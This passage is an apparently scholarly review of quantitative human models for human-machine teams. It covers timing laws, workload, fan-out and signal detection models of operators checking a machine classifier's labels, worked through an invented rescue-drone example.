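# Human models for human-machine teams when machines classify, decide and plan

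## What a human model is and why the machine's new tasks change it

Human-machine teaming is work in which a person and a machine depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Engineers call the person the operator, whether they work alongside the machine, supervise it or only override it when something goes wrong. A human model is a description of the operator that can be used to predict their behaviour, performance or mental state. A simple model might predict how many seconds an operator needs to find a warning on a crowded display. A more ambitious one might estimate the probability that the operator ignores the warning because the last four were false.

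Engineers want human models because trials with real equipment are expensive and cover only a small share of the situations a team will meet. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, a review centred on aviation, Wang and Pinto (2023) point out that a full analysis needs models of the machine, the environment and the human. Engineers can describe the machine because they designed it, and they can model the environment from their knowledge of the application. The human is considerably harder to model because behaviour depends on psychological, neurological and social factors that resist formal description. Some human models consist only of words, but the ones that matter here are precise enough for simulation or mathematical proof.

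Many of the quantities in these models are hidden states, properties of the operator that the modeller has to infer because nobody can observe them. Trust, the operator's expectation that the machine will perform well, is a hidden state, whereas a log file can record reliance, the act of following the machine or leaving it in charge. An operator with no time to check may rely on a machine she distrusts. Wang and Pinto note that critics have dismissed trust, workload and similar constructs as "folk" models with more common-sense appeal than scientific basis, while defenders have answered with a large body of experiments and computational models. They conclude that engineers have found the constructs useful even though they are hard to define and measure.

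### A team of one person and six drones

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that the word "team" promises more than designers can deliver and will mislead users. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves the human's goals and the human stays in control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US study of military uses, reports this objection and rejects it. The committee grants that current systems fall well short of good teammates, but defends the word because the human and the machine are interdependent. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map but doesn't have to coordinate roles with them. A system with some independence in how it carries out its part does have a role that must be coordinated with the soldier's. The committee also holds that being on a team doesn't imply equal authority or responsibility.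 For modelling, the interdependence matters more than the name, because a model of the person or the machine alone will predict badly once each one's actions depend on the other's.

One of the committee's examples is the response to the 2021 collapse of a condominium in Surfside, Florida. Military and police personnel worked there with trained search dogs and with drones whose data needed manual processing after each flight. Suppose instead that the drones process their own images, and that after an earthquake one operator at a ground station supervises six of them over a district of collapsed housing. Software on each drone labels every image "survivor" or "no survivor". When an image is doubtful, the drone decides whether to turn back for a second look, which uses four minutes of battery that it could have used to search new ground. The drones also plan which blocks to search, in what order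 and with which aircraft. The operator can overturn any label, redraw the plan, and order or cancel any second look.

This example is invented and its numbers are illustrative. We use it throughout because it contains the three kinds of strategic task that machines have begun to take over: classifying, choosing under uncertainty and planning. A strategic task involves working out what to do and why, rather than carrying out an action someone has already chosen.

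### Two uses for the same kind of model

Before the drones fly, a designer wants a model of this operator to predict how many survivors the team will miss if one person supervises six drones instead of four. The prediction concerns operators in general, and the computation can run overnight. If the team would miss too many survivors, the designer changes the system before anyone depends on it.

The machine can also use a human model during the mission to keep estimating how one particular operator is working at that moment. The operator may be checking each label carefully or may have stopped looking an hour ago. The system has to make this estimate from what it can observe, such as clicks, delays and overrides, and soon enough to change what the drones do next.

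*Future Directions in Human Machine Teaming Workshop* (Laird, Ranganath and Gershman, 2019), the report of a meeting sponsored by the US Department of Defense, draws a related distinction between implicit models, which are built into the machine through the designer's assumptions about the person, and explicit models, which the machine itself holds. A drone that always waits ten seconds for the operator's confirmation embodies an assumption about how fast people answer, although nothing in its software represents a person. A drone with an explicit model could wait longer when the operator is busy with another alert.

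*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (Midwood, 2026) proposes an explicit model called a "pilot digital twin". This is a computational model of an individual pilot that estimates physiological and mental state from sensor data and forecasts changes, such as overload during a coming sequence of tasks. Each forecast would include the quantity predicted, the time horizon, a confidence level and the conditions that would invalidate it. By default, the twin would have no authority to command the aircraft. A separate flight-management system would combine the forecasts with information about the mission and act only within limits fixed in advance. The paper reports no trial of the system but sets out propositions to test, including that models fitted to individual pilots will predict better than thresholds drawn from the whole population.

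The two uses interact, because giving the machine a running estimate of the operator makes the prediction before deployment harder. The operator and the machine will then each react to the other.

### Automation and autonomy

Wang and Pinto use the term "automation" when a machine helps people perform a limited set of tasks in a limited set of environments, so that engineers can write a dedicated program for each case. A controller that holds a drone at sixty metres is an example. They use "autonomy" when there are too many goals and environments for this approach, and the machine has to perceive and decide for itself. Software that looks for people in rubble needs autonomy because no engineer can write a rule for every arrangement of broken concrete.

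The distinction between automation and autonomy matters for the human model as much as for the machine. An engineer who can list the machine's cases can also list the operator's correct response to each, then ask how quickly and reliably the operator will give it. An autonomous machine provides no such list, so the modeller has to reason, as Wang and Pinto put it, about what the system and the human each know of the environment, what the system believes the human knows, and what the human believes the system knows.

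Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, argue instead that since all machines are deterministic and algorithmic, the difference between automation and autonomy depends on how a human perceives the machine. In their example, a pilot sets a heading on an autopilot much as one might pick a floor in a lift, but would recoil if an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but the pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does and can only believe that the drone will help when needed. The National Academies committee uses "autonomy" to mean independence of function, and asks from whom and to do what. By that definition, a spacecraft that shuts itself down under specified conditions is highly autonomous, although engineers wrote the rule in advance and Wang and Pinto would presumably class it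 as automation. Midwood's wording is closer to Wang and Pinto's, in that automation executes predetermined functions while autonomy selects among courses of action under uncertainty.

Part of this disagreement is about wording. Wang and Pinto's dividing line is the most useful for choosing a human model because it marks exactly where case-by-case description stops working. But it doesn't account for whether the operator can foresee what the software will do, and the same software may call for different models of her depending on whether she can. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which a path planner recommended re-routing an unmanned aircraft. When participants could see why, their compliance doubled, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. A model that predicted compliance from trust alone would no longer have been justified, even though the planner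 still chose its routes in the same way.

The main finding of Wang and Pinto's survey is that operator models are much more common for automation than for autonomy. This is their judgement rather than a count, and their review was driven by aviation, so the finding may not hold as strongly in medicine or manufacturing. But the details of the survey support it. None of the simulation models they compare represents what the operator knows or believes. Cognitive architectures (programs that simulate general mechanisms of perception, memory and action) are general-purpose models of the mind, but they are brittle and take a lot of work to fill with the relevant knowledge. Simpler statistical models are easier to build but generalise poorly to new tasks.

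The finding reflects a difference in subject matter. Interface-level models describe how people perceive displays, move controls, divide attention and handle workload, while higher-level cognitive models describe judgement, choice, goals, plans or beliefs. The survey lists a fair number of higher-level models of choice, but none of people whose partner also makes choices.

### The machine moves into the middle

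Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It takes a simple four-stage view of human information processing and applies it to machines: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic.

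The rescue drones can be built up this way. A basic drone carries a camera and holds its altitude, so it acquires information and carries out simple actions, while the operator studies every picture. With a classifier on board, the machine takes over analysis, and the operator sees mainly the images it has flagged. If a rule determines when the drone takes a second look, the machine also makes that decision. With a planner, it makes decisions for the whole mission and flies it without manual control. Machines did not take on these functions strictly in order, since autopilots carried out actions long before software could sort photographs. Analysis and decision, the two middle functions, were automated more recently, and they include the strategic tasks.

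Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They therefore judge a design first by its effects on the person, which include mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and second by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. The change in activity is awkward for a modeller, as the classifier shows. Before the classifier is introduced, the operator searches pictures herself, and a model of visual search can predict how long she takes and how often she misses someone. Afterwards, she judges the classifier's labels. The visual search model still correctly describes how she looks at a picture, but it has no term for how readily she overturns a label.

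### What each member represents about the other

The framework in Laird and colleagues, from a workshop of 21 researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics, psychology and neuroscience, describes what a person and a machine must represent about each other. Each team member, human or machine, holds models of itself, its teammate and the team. The models of self and teammate cover beliefs, desires, intentions and capabilities, while the team model covers only desires and intentions. Two cooks preparing a meal use these models to settle on a dish, divide the work and empty a heavy pot together. Each can also predict what the other will do outside the shared task, such as stopping to answer the phone, so they need to talk much less.

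The scheme is symmetrical, so a model of the operator has to include the operator's picture of the drones, including any mistakes in it. The workshop participants warned that people readily ascribe human-like intentions and beliefs to machines, even to shapes moving on a screen, and so become overconfident in what a machine can do. An operator may assume that a drone that has passed over a house knows the cellar is empty, when the software has only labelled the roof.

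The participants did not settle how much detail a machine needs in its model of the person, and they expected the answer to vary between teams. In some teams, knowing the person's goals might be enough. In others, the machine would work best if it could predict the person's movements to within a fraction of a second.

They forecast that within 5 to 10 years (2024 to 2029), machines would have simple language skills and do simple planning and reasoning in controlled conditions. They expected it to take 10 to 20 years for machines to anticipate a teammate's capabilities and intentions and apply what they had learned to entirely new situations.

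By 2026 the machine's abilities had exceeded the nearer forecast, at least for work done on a computer. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent completes successfully 50% of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest horizon its present tasks can measure reliably. Work of that length takes more than simple planning. But the tasks come mostly from software work, and a 50% success rate would be a poor standard for a search for survivors. The measure also doesn't cover how an agent copes with smoke, a failing camera or a tired partner.

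Progress on the machine's model of the person seems slower. For the same 5 to 10 years, Laird and colleagues had called for personalised models that track a teammate through a specific task and update during it. In September 2026, Midwood still treated such a model as something to validate, first in simulation, and noted that physiological measures vary widely between individuals and transfer poorly from controlled settings to operations. One proposal cannot represent every field, but this one is consistent with the gap that Wang and Pinto found three years earlier.

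For the drones, modelling can start from the four functions. Planning is part of deciding, but it has its own row in the table below because a plan commits all six aircraft for hours, while a second look commits one for four minutes.

| Machine function | What the drones do | Work left to the operator | Quantity the model must predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Photograph the district | Notice gaps in coverage and failing cameras | Probability that she notices a gap within a given time |
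| Analyse information | Label each image "survivor" or "no survivor" | Check labels and overturn wrong ones | Probability that she accepts a label when it is right, and when it is wrong |
| Decide, one case at a time | Choose whether to take a second look | Let the choice stand or override it | Probability of an override, given the drone's stated confidence and its record so far |
| Decide, for the whole mission | Plan which blocks to search, in what order and with which drone | Set priorities, add what the drones cannot know, revise the plan | The goal she is pursuing and the change she will make next |
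| Act | Fly the planned route | Take over when a flight goes wrong | Time until she takes control, and the chance that she recovers the aircraft |

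## Models of the operator at the interface and the questions they cannot answer

Psychologists and engineers have modelled people at displays and controls since the 1950s, and their models are good enough for much of what the drone operator does. The models predict how long she takes to press a button, how well she can fly a drone by hand, where she looks, and when she has too much to do at once. In each case the modeller already knows what she is trying to do and how she will do it. Checking a drone's label is harder to model, because the main question is whether she should have accepted the label, and a model can predict when she clicks to within about half a second without answering it.

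### Pointing, choosing and clicking

Fitts' law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954, gives the time needed to move a finger or cursor to a target. Wang and Pinto explain it by analogy with a noisy communication channel: the distance to the target, D, is the signal, the target's width, W, is the noise, and the difficulty of the movement is the logarithm of D/W. Interface designers commonly add 1 to the ratio so that the difficulty cannot fall below zero:

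T = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

The constants a and b depend on the person and the pointing device. If the "accept" button is 50 pixels wide and 350 pixels from the cursor, the difficulty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Doubling the button's width lowers the difficulty to about 2.2 bits, which saves the operator about an eighth of a second per label at 0.15 seconds per bit. A designer needs little more than this to decide where to put the buttons.

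The Hick-Hyman law covers the time taken to choose among responses. The more uncertain the choice, the longer it takes:

T = a + bH, where H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th response. With n equally likely responses, H is log₂ n, so going from two options to four adds as much time as going from four to eight. The law suits practised choices in which each signal has a known response, such as pressing the right key for each type of alert. An operator who accepts half of the labels and overturns the other half faces 1 bit of uncertainty per label. If she comes to accept 90% of them, H falls to 0.47 bits, and the law predicts that she will answer faster. The prediction is the same whether 90% of the labels are correct or only 60% are.

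Most tasks involve a sequence of such actions. In 1980, Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell proposed the keystroke-level model, which adds up standard times for the elementary steps. Preparing mentally for an action takes 1.35 seconds, pointing with a mouse takes 1.10 seconds, and pressing or releasing a mouse button takes 0.10 seconds. To accept a label, the drone operator prepares, points and clicks:

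1.35 + 1.10 + 0.20 = 2.65 seconds

The model's typical error is about 21%, or roughly half a second here. It applies to skilled users who make no mistakes on a routine task, and the analyst has to write out every step beforehand. It is often good enough for comparing two screen layouts before anyone has built either. But the 1.35 seconds is a standard allowance for getting ready to act and includes no time for weighing evidence, so the predicted time to accept a label is 2.65 seconds whether the label is right or wrong.

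GOMS, from the same three researchers, adds some of the structure that the keystroke-level model lacks. It stands for goals, operators, methods and selection rules, where "operators" are elementary steps rather than people. A method is a sequence of steps that achieves a goal, and a selection rule determines which method the person uses when several would work. A GOMS model of the drone operator might contain the rule "if the drone reports more than 90% confidence, accept the label without opening the image; otherwise open it". The model would then predict which sequence she follows as well as how long it takes. But the analyst wrote that rule, so the designer still needs to find out when the drone operator opens the image.

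Within their range, these models can predict performance better than intuition does. New England Telephone considered new workstations that required fewer keystrokes, which should have made its staff faster. A version of GOMS that allows for overlapping actions predicted that productivity would instead fall by 3%. In a four-month trial covering 78,240 calls, it fell by 4%. Productivity fell because the new design did not use the time that staff spent waiting anyway, which could be seen from the model but not from the call times alone. The method could safely be an input to the model because everyone involved knew how to handle a call.

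### Flying by hand and watching six feeds

If a drone's automation fails, the operator may have to fly it herself, correcting errors continuously rather than in separate clicks. The crossover model, which the engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues developed in the 1960s, describes this kind of control. People adapt to the vehicle they are flying, so that the person and the vehicle together behave in much the same way even when the vehicle changes. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, write the model as

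Yₕ(jω) · Yₚ(jω) = ω₀ e^(−jωτ) / jω

Yₕ and Yₚ describe how the human and the aircraft respond to a signal of frequency ω. The delay τ includes the person's own lag, and the crossover frequency ω₀ is roughly the highest frequency at which the person can still correct errors. In this model, the aircraft moves back towards its target at a speed proportional to the error τ seconds earlier.

The equation implies that the combined system is stable only if ω₀τ is less than π/2. If the operator's delay is 0.3 seconds, ω₀ must stay below about 5.2 radians per second. A radio link that adds 0.2 seconds lowers this limit to about 3.1, so she has to make slower corrections or the drone will swing from side to side. A designer can use this limit to decide whether manual control over the link is feasible.

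The model holds for frequencies near ω₀ and for steady conditions. Eraslan and colleagues warn that such models may fail after an anomaly, such as damage that changes how the aircraft responds. For those cases they propose a model in which the pilot takes over from the autopilot when the aircraft's reserve of control power changes at a rate three standard deviations away from normal. In their simulator trials, however, a sound cued participants to take control, so the trials did not show whether a pilot would have intervened unprompted.

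Most of the time the operator flies nothing and watches six camera feeds and a map. The SEEV model predicts how she divides her attention among them. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and in its usual form the model is a weighted sum for each area of the display:

Attention = s · salience − f · effort + x · expectancy + v · value

The analyst compares SEEV scores across areas to estimate the probability that the operator looks at each one. A flashing border raises a feed's salience, while placing the feed on a second monitor raises the effort of looking at it. Expectancy is high when a feed changes often, and value reflects the consequences of missing something there. The model suits questions such as how long a failing camera might go unnoticed. But the operator may neglect a feed because she believes the drone will report its own faults, and SEEV has no term for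 that belief. An analyst who knew about it could lower that feed's value by hand. SEEV also predicts only where operators look, although two operators can look at the same picture for equally long and reach different conclusions.

Looking is only part of the load. Multiple resource theory holds that people have several separate pools of mental capacity rather than one. Wang and Pinto describe these as varying by sense (such as vision or hearing), by stage (perceiving, processing or acting) and by the form of the information (spatial or verbal). Two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pool. In its simplest form, the workload on pool k at time t is a sum over the tasks in progress:

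Wₖ(t) = Σᵢ dᵢₖ

where dᵢₖ is the demand that task i places on pool k. Suppose that checking an image places a demand of 5 on vision, following the map a demand of 4, and listening to a radio report a demand of 4 on hearing. If the limit for each pool is 7, the operator can check images while she listens, but not while she follows the map. The designer might therefore have the system announce changes of route aloud.

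IMPRINT, a US Army simulation tool, applies this idea to whole missions. The analyst lays out the tasks as a network and gives each task a trigger, a duration, workload values and a probability of failure. The software runs the mission many times with random variation and shows where the load peaks. Fuller versions of multiple resource theory also predict which task will suffer and how the person will shift her capacity. Such a simulation may be enough to decide whether one person can run the ground station during the busiest ten minutes.

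But workload is a poor guide to the quality of supervision. Wang and Pinto cite evidence that performance can also fall when workload is low, for example because of boredom, and that people often work harder as a task becomes more difficult, which hides the strain. An operator who has stopped opening the images has a lower workload than one who studies them all, so in a workload simulation she would appear to have spare capacity.

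### How many drones can one person supervise?

Timing models lead naturally to the question of team size. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, define neglect time as the expected time for which a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is the average time the operator must spend to restore or maintain that performance. Together they give an estimate of fan-out, the number of vehicles that one person can control effectively:

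Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

While one drone runs unattended, the operator can serve as many others as fit into its neglect time, and the formula adds 1 to count the first drone. Suppose each drone can run for 50 seconds before it needs her. If each interaction consists of accepting a label, which takes 2.65 seconds, the formula gives 50/2.65 + 1, or about 20 drones. If she also spends 15 seconds judging the image, each interaction takes 17.65 seconds and the result falls to about 4 drones.

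Both calculations apply the formula correctly, but the result is 4 drones if she judges the images and 20 if she doesn't. The designer has to decide which case applies before using the formula. A designer might instead take the interaction time from a log of past missions, but the less the operator in the log checked the images, the shorter that time would be and the more drones she would appear able to handle. If she had stopped looking at the images, the logged time would be 2.65 seconds per label, and the formula would give 20 drones.

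The rescue team has six drones, each with a neglect time of 50 seconds. In that time the operator must attend to the other five, so she can spend 10 seconds on each. Accepting takes 2.65 seconds, which leaves 7.35, about half of what she needs to judge an image. She could keep up by judging just under half of the images and accepting the rest unseen. The team may lose very little if she judges the doubtful ones, but if she judges whichever images arrive when she is free, she may accept most of the classifier's mistakes. Her average interaction time and the fan-out are the same in both cases.

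An operator's knowledge of the classifier also affects whether she accepts its labels. Suppose one operator has learned that the software confuses rolled carpets with bodies, and a colleague on the next shift has not. They use the same screen and are equally skilled with a mouse, so the timing models make the same predictions for both, even though the first will overturn labels that the second accepts.

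### When advice becomes a saving of time

Fan-out treats every interaction as average and leaves out the time the operator spends deciding which vehicle needs help. Crandall and colleagues replaced the two averages with four probability distributions estimated from logs. These describe how a vehicle's state changes while the operator attends to it, how it changes while she does not, how long she takes to choose the next vehicle, and which one she chooses. A simulation combines them to predict how the whole team performs.

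In their experiment, 64 people each commanded simulated teams of two, four, six and eight vehicles on an eight-minute mission to collect objects from a building. Instead of interpreting camera images, participants found US cities on a map. The researchers built their model from the 16 participants who had no decision aids, then used it to predict the results of three other groups of 16, who had a vision aid, more autonomous vehicles, or both.

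The vision aid marked two suggested cities and was right about 70–75% of the time. A separate evaluation showed that it shortened each search by about five seconds on average, so the researchers shortened the searches in their recorded data and changed nothing else. They also scaled the results to correct for the model's initial errors, and all the predictions for this group then fell within the 95% confidence intervals. The model represented a fallible adviser only as a saving of time. That probably worked because a wrong suggestion delayed the participant by a few seconds and she still had to find the right city. In the rescue mission, a wrong suggestion that the operator accepts can lead to a death without delaying her.

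The model's predictions were less accurate for the more autonomous vehicles, which chose their own destinations in some situations unless the operator overruled them within 15 seconds. The model predicted that small teams would lose fewer vehicles with this feature, but they lost more, although the increase was not statistically significant. The prediction for two-vehicle teams fell outside the confidence interval. Crandall and colleagues suggest that participants may have trusted the vehicles too much, but call this explanation unsubstantiated. They acknowledge that their model could not have predicted such an effect because it does not explicitly represent trust.

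Even an operator's timing can change when the machine takes over a decision. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) used the same kind of simulation to work out which robot an operator should attend to at each moment. Twelve participants then supervised eight robots in three ways: choosing robots themselves, choosing with the computer's recommendations, and letting the computer choose. At first the predictions failed because an upgraded computer had a more sensitive scroll wheel, which cut the average search from 20 seconds to 15. After this was corrected, the model still overestimated how many objects participants would collect when the computer chose. They took 1.6 seconds longer per interaction than the model assumed, apparently because they sometimes had to work out what was happening with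 a robot they had not chosen.

The predictions fitted once the researchers put in the observed times, but by then they were no longer predictions of an untried system. The three arrangements did not differ significantly in score, and Crandall and colleagues concluded that such a model should guide operators' attention rather than dictate it. An extra 1.6 seconds, added to the 2.65 seconds for accepting a label, would reduce the fan-out from about 20 drones to about 13.

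### Capacity is still a limit

A fair defence of these models is that operators need time to use good judgement. In an earlier study of 16 people that Crandall and colleagues re-analysed, teams scored best with four to six robots. With eight, operators could have matched the performance of a six-robot team by leaving a few robots idle, but only three did so. Most operators had more robots than they could use, however well they understood each one.

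The same argument applies to people who review the work of AI. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a submarine technician who monitors a cybersecurity display for nearly a thousand network nodes. AI software investigates possible attacks and writes out its reasoning for the technician to review, but it writes faster than anyone can read. The paper cites a 2023 industry figure of 4,484 alerts a day for an average security team, or about one every 19 seconds. The teams could not deal with 67% of them.

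Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the technician's load from data that the submarine already records. For example, more than 15 tracked contacts or three manoeuvres within an hour would count as high load, and the system would then hold back low-value alerts. They have not yet tested the idea, and they describe the link between these data and the quality of human review as a hypothesis. They also recognise that a system that handles more alerts by itself may train the technician to approve whatever it does, so the proposal has to account for reliance as well as capacity. They would therefore keep a record of every hidden alert and have the technician review a sample from time to time.

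The reply is right about the limit. With twelve drones and a neglect time of 50 seconds, the operator would have about 4.5 seconds for each drone. After subtracting the time it takes to accept a label, she would have less than 2 seconds to judge the image. If each image needs a proper look, a designer can reject that arrangement without any theory of judgement. With four drones she would have enough time to look, but the calculation does not show that she would use it.

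### A recent model of nuclear control rooms

Interface-level models have continued to improve, and a recent example shows what they now include. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, predict how long people take to complete each step of a procedure in a digital nuclear control room. The time matters for safety because an operator can choose the right action and still finish too late. ATIM borrows its stages of perception, thought and movement from the cognitive architecture ACT-R, although its reported predictions come from a single equation:

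T = K₁N(1 + S) + [a + b log₂(D/50 + 1)] + K₂S + αSN

N is the number of elements visible on the screen, S is the proportion of pairs of elements with similar names, and D is the distance the cursor travels in pixels. The first term represents visual search, which takes longer on crowded screens, especially when names are easily confused. The bracketed term is a form of Fitts' law that assumes every target is 50 pixels wide, because the data did not consistently include the real widths. The third term represents the time needed to tell similar names apart, and the last term adds a delay when a screen is both crowded and confusing.

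Students and experienced operators read printed procedures and checked the corresponding values on a simulated control panel. The researchers removed 19 outliers from the 567 successful trials and sorted the remaining 548 into three types of task. They then fitted the equation's five constants separately for each type and each group of participants. They tested the result by fitting the constants to 70% of the trials and predicting the other 30%.

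On the held-out trials, the average error per step was 3.17 seconds, and the correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.664. The model therefore captures a real pattern, but that correlation corresponds to only about 44% of the variation between steps. In the error analysis, the predictions for 14 of the 69 step averages were off by more than 5 seconds. The model predicted 15.66 seconds for a step that took students 25.33 seconds, and 11.06 seconds for one that took them 2.33 seconds. Xiao and colleagues think some of these errors arose when participants hesitated, searched again or double-checked a value.

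The held-out trials came from the same experiment, so they don't show how the model would perform on a different interface. The researchers also did not compare it with a simpler model. They report that the equation predicts experienced operators better than students, but the overall figures given with that comparison match the full dataset rather than the held-out trials, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well the model generalises to either group.

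The fitted constants also raise doubts about what the terms measure. In four of the six sets, K₂, the constant for telling similar names apart, fell to the lowest value the researchers allowed. This happened even in the tasks with the most similar names, where the fit assigned more time to starting the movement. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty in those tasks was cognitive. A designer who read the constants literally might move the buttons closer together when the problem was the labels.

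For a team in which the machine gives advice, ATIM's most important restriction is that it uses only successful trials. These trials can show how long a correct check takes, but not how often people check a value and get it wrong. ATIM estimates time reasonably well for a first approximation, and removing every failure made sense for that purpose. For the drone operator, however, the failures would be the most valuable part of the data.

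### Would the prediction change if the machine's advice were wrong?

A designer can check whether any model of the operator predicts different behaviour when the machine's label is wrong. Suppose that two drone images look equally cluttered and both carry the label "no survivor", but in one of them a hand is visible under a slab. The keystroke-level model gives 2.65 seconds for accepting either label, and Fitts' law gives the same pointing time for both. ATIM's prediction would also be the same unless the wrong label changed the number of elements on the screen, their names or the distance to the button. SEEV might predict that the operator looks at the hand, but not that she then overturns the label.

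An unchanged prediction does not matter when a designer is choosing the size of a button or working out how much radio delay a pilot can tolerate. But it means the model cannot predict how many survivors the team will miss, because that depends on what the operator does when a label is wrong.

IMPRINT can pass this test, but only with numbers that the simulation does not produce. Its task network lets the analyst enter a probability of failure for checking a label. If the analyst enters one probability for all labels, the prediction stays the same when a label is wrong. The prediction would change as it should if the analyst entered separate probabilities for correct and incorrect labels, but these have to come from a model of how the operator judges the label.

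## Modelling the person who checks a machine's classifications

A simulation of the rescue team requires separate probabilities for right and wrong labels, which signal detection theory can supply. Researchers developed the theory in the 1950s for problems such as spotting a faint echo on a radar screen, and Wang and Pinto consider it one of the most successful quantitative theories of human performance.

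The theory assumes that every image gives the operator some amount of evidence for a survivor. Images with survivors give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary and the two distributions overlap, so no rule can sort the images perfectly. She answers "survivor" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff, which is her criterion. Her hit rate is the share of survivor images to which she answers "survivor", and her false-alarm rate is the share of empty images to which she gives the same answer. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, two statistics describe her completely:

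d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions, and a value of 0 means she is guessing. The criterion, c, is 0 when she favours neither answer, positive when she is reluctant to say "survivor" and negative when she says it readily.

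If the operator has a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion, she detects 77% of survivors and raises false alarms on 23% of empty images. A colleague with the same d′ and a criterion of 0.5 detects only 60%, with false alarms on 11%. A trial that counted only hits would rate the colleague as less skilled, although the two distinguish survivors from empty images equally well and differ only in how much evidence they require.

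### What a label is worth

The drones' classifier detects 90% of survivors and raises false alarms on 10% of empty images, which gives it a d′ of 2.56. Survivors appear in 5% of the images, so in 10,000 images the classifier flags 450 of the 500 that show a survivor and 950 of the 9,500 that are empty. Only 32% of its 1,400 alarms are correct, because empty images are far more common.

The operator now looks at the flagged images. She agrees with 348 of the correct alarms and 215 of the false ones, so when she and the machine both label an image "survivor", the probability that it shows one is 62%. When she disagrees with an alarm, the probability is still 12%. The machine labels the other 8,600 images "no survivor", and 50 of those labels, or 0.6%, are wrong. If she thinks she sees a survivor in one of these images, the probability that one is there rises to 2%.

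Whether she should act on a 2% probability depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, she should say "survivor" only when the probability exceeds 50%, which requires the machine to raise an alarm and her to agree with it. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1 in 101, or just under 1%. She should then accept every alarm, since the probability is still 12% when she disagrees with one, and she should overturn a "no survivor" label whenever she thinks she sees someone.

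### A separate criterion for each label

These sums treat her judgement as a plain yes or no. She actually has more or less evidence, and she can ask for more of it after one label than after the other. The psychologists Robinson and Sorkin proposed this contingent criterion model in 1985, and it is now the usual account of how people use a yes-or-no aid, according to Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a recent experiment on diagnostic aids, gives the best cutoff for equal costs. With unequal costs, the formula becomes

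c* = (1/d′) ln [ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

where d′ is the operator's own sensitivity and p is the probability of a survivor once she knows the label but has not looked at the image.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, her best criterion is 0.50 after an alarm and 3.43 after "no survivor". The second is so strict that she would almost never overturn the label. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, both criteria fall by ln(100)/1.5, or 3.07, to −2.57 and 0.36. She would then accept nearly every alarm, including 97% of the false ones. After "no survivor", she would catch 33 of the 50 people the classifier missed, but raise about 1,150 new false alarms. She would therefore accept a "no survivor" label 87% of the time when it is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong. An analyst can enter these two rates into a task simulation.

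The costs also determine which images she should check. With equal costs, checking the alarms removes most of the classifier's errors, and checking the rest removes almost none. At 100 to 1, counting a false alarm as one unit of cost, checking all 1,400 alarms saves about 12 units, while checking the 8,600 images labelled "no survivor" saves about 2,100. An interface that mainly shows her flagged images would then direct her to the ones where checking helps least.

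Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. In this model, an operator with automation bias shifts their criterion too far in response to the machine's label. An observer cannot detect this from the rate of agreement alone. An operator who accepts practically every "no survivor" label is making ideal use of the classifier if the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is 100 times as bad as the other error, the same behaviour is no longer ideal, because it leaves nearly all of the 50 people behind.

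### When both make the same mistakes

Even among images of the same kind, the operator's errors are often related to the classifier's. A rolled carpet can look like a body to software and to a tired person, and dust can hide a hand from both. The calculation so far does not include this relationship.

Suppose the operator keeps her overall rates of 77% and 23%, but the classifier's false alarms mislead her 60% of the time, and she sees only 30% of the survivors it misses. Her agreement with an alarm now raises the probability of a survivor from 32% to 39%, instead of to 62%. When she sees a survivor in an image labelled "no survivor", the probability is 0.94% instead of 2%, just below the threshold of 1 in 101. On a yes-or-no judgement she should no longer overturn the label, even though neither she nor the classifier has become less accurate.

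A designer has to give the person and the machine the same images and count the errors they share, because separate tests cannot reveal this overlap. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes the correlation between their errors in a signal detection model of both members. It also defines a correlation threshold relevant to complementarity, the usual term for a team outperforming its better member.

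### How people use an aid in practice

The contingent criterion model gives the best performance the operator could achieve. Bartlett and McCarley measured how far people fall short of this in three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 participants. Participants played geologists sorting a fictional mineral by colour. Each image was a square of blue and orange dots in which one colour had a slight majority, 52% to 48% on average. After practice, participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time. They saw the aid's answer first, and after every trial they learned whether their own answer was correct. In the first and third experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence. The third experiment added points for correct answers.

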